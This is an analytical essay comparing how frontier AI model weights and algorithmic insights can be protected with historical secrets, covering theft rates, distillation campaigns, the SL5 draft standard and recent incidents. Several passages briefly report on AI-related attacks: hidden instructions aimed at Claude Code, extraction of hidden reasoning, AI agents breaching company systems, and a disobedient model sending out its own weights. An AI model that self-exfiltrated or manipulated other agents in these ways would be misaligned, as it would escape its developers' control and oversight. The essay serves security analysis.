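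Corona is mainly an example of secrecy from the public. Nobody has shown that Soviet intelligence tried and failed to get the camera's specifications, and Soviet intelligence easily bought those of the KH-11. Differential cryptanalysis and public-key cryptography show how long a secret can last before other researchers discover it independently, but nobody is known to have tried to steal either one.

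Stealth is the best of the four cases. The Soviets had a vigorous programme to penetrate American aerospace companies, a clear military need and years to work. They came to understand the technology well but never put a stealth aircraft into service. This is a partial counterexample, because only the ability to build the aircraft stayed protected, and because Soviet indifference and the collapse of 1991 explain some of the delay.

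Crypto AG kept its secret from Iran, even though Iran suspected its machines and questioned one of its salesmen. But Iran's codebreakers were much less capable than those of the leading powers.

Between June and November 1940, Italy gave its army, navy and air force new codebooks. Britain had some of the best codebreakers in the world, and they broke the machine cipher that Italy used for shipping, but Hinsley said that they could not read the new codebooks. By the spring of 1941, he added in his 1992 lecture, all the Italian service ciphers had become unreadable. If the codebooks held until Italy surrendered in September 1943, they protected its messages for about three years. They resisted codebreaking, but Hinsley did not say how hard Britain tried to steal a copy.

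## How a file of model weights differs from the secrets that lasted

If Italy had learned that Britain had a copy of its new codebooks, it could have printed another edition. An AI company can't do anything similar after a theft, because the stolen weights keep working whatever happens to the original. According to RAND, the weights of one leading model, and perhaps of a second, had already leaked permanently by 2024.

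### A famous file that a thief could run at once

The Soviet Union knew what Corona was for but not, as far as anyone has shown, how small an object its cameras could see. Stealing a file of model weights would leave no comparable secret, because the file contains everything the model can do. Rivals also know who owns the best models, what access to them costs and how they score on tests. Even an unreleased model may attract attention. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, every intelligence service could conclude that those models were worth stealing.

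A thief could start using a stolen file of weights quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download the weights of its best model, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install a free program and another to start the model. A stolen private model would come without instructions, so the thief would have to work out its architecture and perhaps write some software. A laboratory that already builds its own models could do both, but a factory with stolen drawings of the F-117 would still have had to learn to work with its materials.

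The thief would also need suitable chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Just holding them in memory would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. This would stop most amateurs but not a state or a large company.

A company can't keep the weights offline, because customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour. Sella Nevo, interviewed in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract the weights. Engineers trust cryptographic keys more, because after decades of trial and error they know a machine can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. They don't have that experience with models, and researchers have already extracted chunks of one OpenAI model just by sending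 it queries.

The software around the weights is also becoming easier to attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at a cost on the order of $1,000. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, and the leading companies have better models than most attackers do. But companies now have less time to install a fix before somebody exploits the flaw it repairs.

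### What size buys

The file's size is its best natural protection. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project. At 3,000 characters a page, those would fill about 30 megabytes as plain text. A one-terabyte model is about 33,000 times as large, so nobody could memorise it or carry it out of the building on paper.

Size matters most when the thief has to send the file over a network. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send a 1-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, sending the same file takes 100 days.

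| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-terabyte model | 2.2 hours | 100 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, half a byte per parameter (1.4 terabytes) | 3.1 hours | 140 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, two bytes per parameter (5.6 terabytes) | 12.4 hours | 560 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer. If the security staff have a 1 percent chance of spotting it on any given day, they have a 63 percent chance of spotting it over 100 days, but only about a 0.1 percent chance if it takes 2.2 hours. The thief also needs nearly all of the file, since a model with half its weights missing probably won't work. By contrast, half of John Walker's key lists would still have let the Soviets read the messages from half the days.

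A patient intruder could still succeed. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about 14 months. At 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder could take more than 4 terabytes in that time. A thief inside the building could avoid the network and copy a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive.

The limit would also be hard to apply to a busy service. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would legitimately send out 4 terabytes of text daily, four times the size of a one-terabyte file of weights. The company would therefore have to set a separate limit for each group of machines that holds a copy of the weights. A thief who broke into 100 of these groups could take a different hundredth of the file from each and have all of it within a day.

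### Ideas leak more easily than files

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, are harder to protect than weights. A company can rule out many kinds of attack by keeping its weights on central servers and off employees' laptops, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of modern language models, are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

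Differential cryptanalysis was also short enough to reveal in conversation, but an employee of an AI company can't leak model weights that way.

Weights have another advantage over most of the historical secrets, because people can use them without being able to read them. John Cairncross and Klaus Fuchs couldn't have done their jobs without reading or understanding the secrets they betrayed. But Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct read access to the full weights. RAND recommends interfaces that let employees run a model but not copy its weights. If these interfaces work, most people who use the weights won't be able to steal them.

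A company may still need copies of the weights in several places, and each copy gives an attacker another target. RAND's work on weights considered five settings: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public and installation on customers' premises.

RAND based its comparison of insights and weights largely on the judgement of 20 experts it consulted from May 2025, not on a count of thefts. Several experts from ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. But the main conclusion is hard to dispute, since an idea can leak by nearly every route that a file can and by many others.

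Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately and may also reveal some of the techniques behind it. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned of such improvements could catch up without stealing the weights, so a company that protects only its weights may still lose its lead.

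### Selling answers compared with acting on Ultra

Britain needed cover sources because acting on Ultra could have exposed it. An AI company doesn't need them, because everyone knows it has the model. Customers can learn how the model behaves by querying it, but they normally can't learn its weights that way.

A model's answers are still valuable to a rival. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights, so the original file stays secret, but the developer has acquired some of the stronger model's abilities.

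A limit on outgoing data does little to stop this. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might easily make. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a leading model's weights. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack that used only 100,000 queries.

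American officials have argued that distillation is a poor substitute for developing a model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models might not last as methods of detecting distillation improved (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). A developer that relies on another model's answers loses its source when it loses access, whereas a thief with the weights could keep querying the stolen model indefinitely and use it to train others.

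### The American accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusation against each company.

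| Company | Alleged period | What the agencies said it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | No date reported | Extracted reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions |
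| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Took reasoning and coding abilities |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

According to the advisory, the companies used fake accounts and grey-market services known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. They also tried to extract reasoning that the provider hides by asking models to narrate the reasoning behind earlier answers.

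The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing it. They advised American companies to consider subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. The NSA once did something similar to Crypto AG's customers by weakening machines that still appeared to work. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

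None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

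The commerce ministry was right that borrowing goes both ways. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models chose to publish them. The agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses, so the American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and breaches of the companies' terms.

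Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained its progress, saying that Kimi K3, released in July, owed its gains to original architecture, as the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The same article calls K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is weak evidence, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the same base model as K3, according to the Korean article *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), so it would have inherited anything K3 had gained from distillation.

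Distillation also appears to be widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). But the documents don't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own research.

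### How long the weights need to stay secret

A model's commercial lead fades quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best closed models had reached the scores of the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro also costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

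A thief who began copying a one-terabyte model on its release day, at 10 gigabytes a day, would finish after 100 days. If an equally good model became free to download 93 days after that release, it would already have been available for a week.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Developers can't train models on private questions, so the longer figure may be more realistic. The gap also depends heavily on the task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on one coding test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4, but only 31.5 on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where a commercial rival scored 65.0.

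All these comparisons use models that the public can buy. A thief who took an unreleased model could gain a larger lead. The thief might also use the model to do AI research whose results would still be valuable after the model was out of date.

If the Defense Science Board was right that tightly controlled information stays secret for five years on average, and the risk of exposure is constant, a secret has a 95 percent chance of lasting its first three months. The chance is probably lower for model weights, because a state that knows the file will soon lose much of its value has a reason to steal it early.

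The danger from misuse can last much longer, and removing a model's dangerous abilities is difficult. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports that the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell only from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. Moonshot can't recall copies already downloaded.

Keeping a dangerous model secret helps only until somebody publishes an equally dangerous one. If open-weight developers continue to catch up within three months and publish everything, even perfect protection delays misuse by only three months. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws.

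If those developers instead withhold their most dangerous models, the leading companies will have to protect theirs for as long as the danger lasts. If a company has an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping a file secret for two years, and the risk stays constant, it has only an 11 to 35 percent chance of keeping the file secret for twenty.

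## Which historical protections an AI developer could rebuild, and at what cost

An AI company can't hide that it has a powerful model, and it can't count on thieves lacking the skill to run a stolen copy. But it could rebuild most of the other protections that kept older secrets safe, and some companies have started. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) reports measures for securing weights in the policies of 11 developers.

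### What developers have said they do

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 security controls, designed mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists that company's measures. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced more in August 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The last column of the table comes from the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

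| Historical protection | What Anthropic or OpenAI has said it does | What SL5 would add |
|---|---|---|
| Few people able to read the weights | OpenAI gives access only to authorised staff and reviews it regularly | AI chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip |
| Separated work | OpenAI has removed some shared services and cut standing privileges | Sealed-off networks for the weights that run only approved software |
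| Isolated sites | OpenAI controls entry to the sites that host its models and inspects them | Shielded rooms with no link to the internet |
| Vetting | OpenAI screens employees and contractors | Five levels of checks, repeated every 13 to 18 months |
| Two-person approval | Both companies require it for access to weights | Two authorised people always present in the protected rooms |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic has "preliminary" limits, and OpenAI restricts outgoing traffic by default | A fixed cap built into the hardware |
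| Control over use | OpenAI monitors and limits how fast staff can query unreleased models | No connection to customers at all |

In these documents, neither company disclosed how many employees can copy the weights or how low its limits on outgoing data are. OpenAI uses outside testers and auditors, but the certificates it lists cover information security in general.

Anthropic also put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of this level of protection, in a policy quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. That exclusion would have applied to John Cairncross, Klaus Fuchs and George Blake, the kind of insiders who did the most damage in the historical cases.

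Lisa Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the SL5 standard. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she informally estimated that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

### Fewer people who can copy the weights

Two-person approval is cheap, and governments have long relied on it. AI Frontiers reports that the NSA began requiring two people to approve decisions about sensitive data after Edward Snowden leaked the agency's files.

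Invented numbers can illustrate how much it helps to require a second person's approval. Suppose that 50 employees could each copy the weights, and that each has a 2 percent chance of being willing to steal them. The chance of a theft is a little under two thirds if one person can act alone, but about 26 percent if it takes two. With ten employees, requiring a second person lowers the chance from 18 percent to less than 2 percent. The rule therefore reduces the risk by a larger proportion when fewer people have access. The calculation assumes that the second person checks the request properly and that thieves don't recruit each other, although John Walker recruited his friend, brother and son.

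SL5 would go further and keep the weights from the people who run the computers. The weights would reach an AI chip encrypted. The chip would decrypt them internally, do its calculations, and encrypt any sensitive data again before sending it to the rest of the computer. An administrator with full control of the machine would still have no readable copy. Bletchley Park could not have done anything similar, because its translators had to read the decrypts.

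Companies can't yet buy exactly this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of it, and chip makers don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. A thief might also combine permitted operations in a way that leaks data. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its suppliers well before then.

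### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how much data can leave the machines that hold its weights, partly to detect theft. If an unusual amount starts to leave, security systems can block it. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very hard to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed.

The SL5 draft limits how fast weights can be stolen, even if nobody notices the theft. It puts them in a "Weight Enclave", a small network inside a single building, and hardware at the boundary caps the data that can leave. A cap of about 1.4 gigabytes a day would make stealing a one-terabyte model take two years. At four bytes a token, that is roughly 340 million tokens a day, or 170,000 for each of 2,000 researchers, which is more text than most people could read. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would need about 3,000 times as much.

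AI agents doing research would use up the allowance much faster than people do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or releasing only a plan that weaker models outside can carry out.

The cap would also make it harder to train one model across several sites. Network links couldn't connect the enclaves directly, so staff would have to carry any large amount of data between them on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make such training infeasible. The alternative is to trust long-distance links, and the draft leaves open whether any encryption equipment on the market would protect those against a leading state.

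Programmers would have to test every program and have it cryptographically signed before running it inside an enclave. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the protected network, but these steps would delay anyone whose work involves looking inside the model.

### Isolated buildings

SL5 buildings are modeled on the rooms where American officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The buildings have no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off. Staff can't bring in phones or other wireless devices.

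The SL5 draft allows engineers to work in protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to distant data centres by encrypted links. Opponents of such strict security often imagine a new Los Alamos, with engineers required to live at a remote site. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead, and Thiergart agrees that getting them to move to the desert would be extremely hard. Giving up remoteness probably loses little security, since at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos.

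### Vetting and the loss of talent

Under the SL5 draft, people in the most sensitive jobs would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Investigators would interview them and their references. Employees would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and accept some restrictions after leaving the company.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and they don't know whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. Government vetting also has a poor record, and it never caught Oscar Seborer.

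The files that vetting produces are also worth stealing. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes a Chinese theft of 22 million US government personnel records in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). Clearance forms ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to blackmail. An AI company that collected the same information would have to protect it as well as its model weights.

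A company that vets staff strictly could lose many of its best researchers. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the top fifth of AI researchers came from China, based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees. Thiergart says foreigners hold critical technical jobs at American companies and nobody could replace them in time. Leslie Groves accepted a similar security risk to keep talented scientists on the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union got the bomb design.

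American clearances are also slow. A standard background check can take months or years, and in December 2026 the best closed models were only about three months ahead of the best open-weight one. A new employee could still be waiting for clearance when the model they were hired to work on is out of date. Thiergart wants faster checks, designed for the industry, that foreigners can pass. Nobody has shown that such checks would catch spies that government checks miss.

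### Whether strict rules would bind only a few people

Nevo thinks critics exaggerate what staff would have to do under SL5. He told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in sealed rooms is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", because most employees never need to read the full weights. He accepts that most people would dislike the isolation, but says only small groups would have to work in it.

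That is a good answer if the company only wants to protect its weights, but a weaker one if it also wants to protect its algorithmic insights. In a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Nevo and colleagues conclude that guarding ideas against states would restrict daily work much more broadly than guarding a central file. At the top security levels, a company might have to limit where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Thiergart believes that the extreme compartmentation of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI.

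The SL5 draft would also affect more people than Nevo's answer suggests. It requires every computer on the protected network, including those that hold no weights, to be in a protected room. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter such a room without an escort, and even they must work with a second authorised person present. A researcher who only wanted to use the model from a desk would therefore need that vetting or a constant escort. This first draft invites companies to object, and a later version may well relax the rule, because it would otherwise apply to most of a research department.

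A company could accept less protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and only the equivalent of SL2 for insights. That would confine the worst restrictions to a small group but leave the insights easier to steal.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost. Ladish guesses that full SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but calls the estimate uncertain. If it is right, security would add 50 percent to the company's other spending, whereas it added about 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. Much of the money would go on buildings and research that several companies could share. A company that paid for all this alone would fall behind rivals that didn't, which is why Ladish and Nevo both want the government involved.

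As a cheaper interim step, the task force wants companies to start now on the buildings, chips and vetting programmes that take years, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for their help, but this does not commit either company to adopting the standard.

### A microphone and a break-in

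On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into a USB port behind a television in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the case. Security footage showed an engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI put a camera in the room and recorded him looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. They didn't explain in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

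OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone would be useless for stealing weights, because an hour of speech comes to only about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text. That is still plenty to explain a new training method. The draft SL5 standard bans microphones from protected rooms, but a company worried only about its weights might not think to protect a conference room.

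Later that month the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had seen some data but not weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that Anthropic had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed off the access that day.

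The break-in is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights apart from its office systems. But Cathedral isn't known to have tried to reach the weights, and a state wouldn't have announced itself afterwards. The data could also help with a slower attack. It included Slack messages and meeting notes, which often contain algorithmic insights, and details of people's pay. The engineer Thomas Cavanagh tried to sell documents about stealth technology because he was deeply in debt, and a spy agency looking for recruits would find it useful to know which employees earn least.

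Both companies reported on themselves, and did so only weeks after the events. The owners of the historical secrets typically took five years or more to discover a breach.

### Training offline, and outside auditors

OpenAI has cut some of its work off from the internet, mainly because of what its own models might do. In August 2026 it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, SecurityWeek reported. Internal tests had suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It had paused a second time in September after a research model gained limited access.

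A model that can't reach the internet can't send its own weights there, and a thief who has broken into the training machines would also find it harder to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues note that defences against a disobedient model and against a foreign state largely overlap. The protection from keeping the model offline ends once the company starts selling it online.

Outside auditors may soon be able to check more of these claims. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the scope of the audits is settled. Lockheed's stealth programme lost track of thousands of documents while the Pentagon kept its regular inspectors out,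 which is a good argument for letting auditors see the most secret work as well.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

SL5 as drafted doesn't allow anything on the protected network to connect to the outside, so a model kept there couldn't serve customers. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at that level. A company that wanted the strongest protection for its best model might therefore have to stop selling it.

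Some employees at AI companies would like to keep models internal for reasons other than espionage. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the two companies' internal debates, based on conversations with more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

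Restricting a model to internal use would bring the protection of its weights closer to Britain's handling of Ultra. A limited group would work with the model in guarded rooms, and outsiders would see only the results. Rivals couldn't query the model to distill it, and a low cap on outgoing data would become practical. But a spy on the staff would still have access, as Cairncross did. And if two dozen people are willing to discuss unreleased models with a reporter, the secrecy would be looser than Bletchley's from the start.

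The company would give up the income from its best product, which it may need to pay for the next one. If Thiergart and colleagues are right that the best models will soon be worth more for doing AI research than for sale, that loss will shrink, but the models will also become more valuable to a thief. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, already considers unreleased models the main thing worth stealing.

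Fewer outsiders would be able to find the model's faults. The NSA's secrecy about DES excluded the academics who eventually discovered linear cryptanalysis, and a model that only its makers can test has the same problem. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, with oversight from a committee of its board.

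The Cipher Brief article warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about these models than American officials do. It recommends that companies tell the government about them. That would help, although most members of Congress might still not hear about it, as only eight members knew about the stealth programmes.

Secrecy of this kind would also concentrate power. Ultra belonged to a government that voters could remove, and did in July 1945. If a private company kept its best model to itself, a few executives could use abilities that no customer, competitor or regulator had, and stricter security would make it harder for outsiders to find out how the executives used them.
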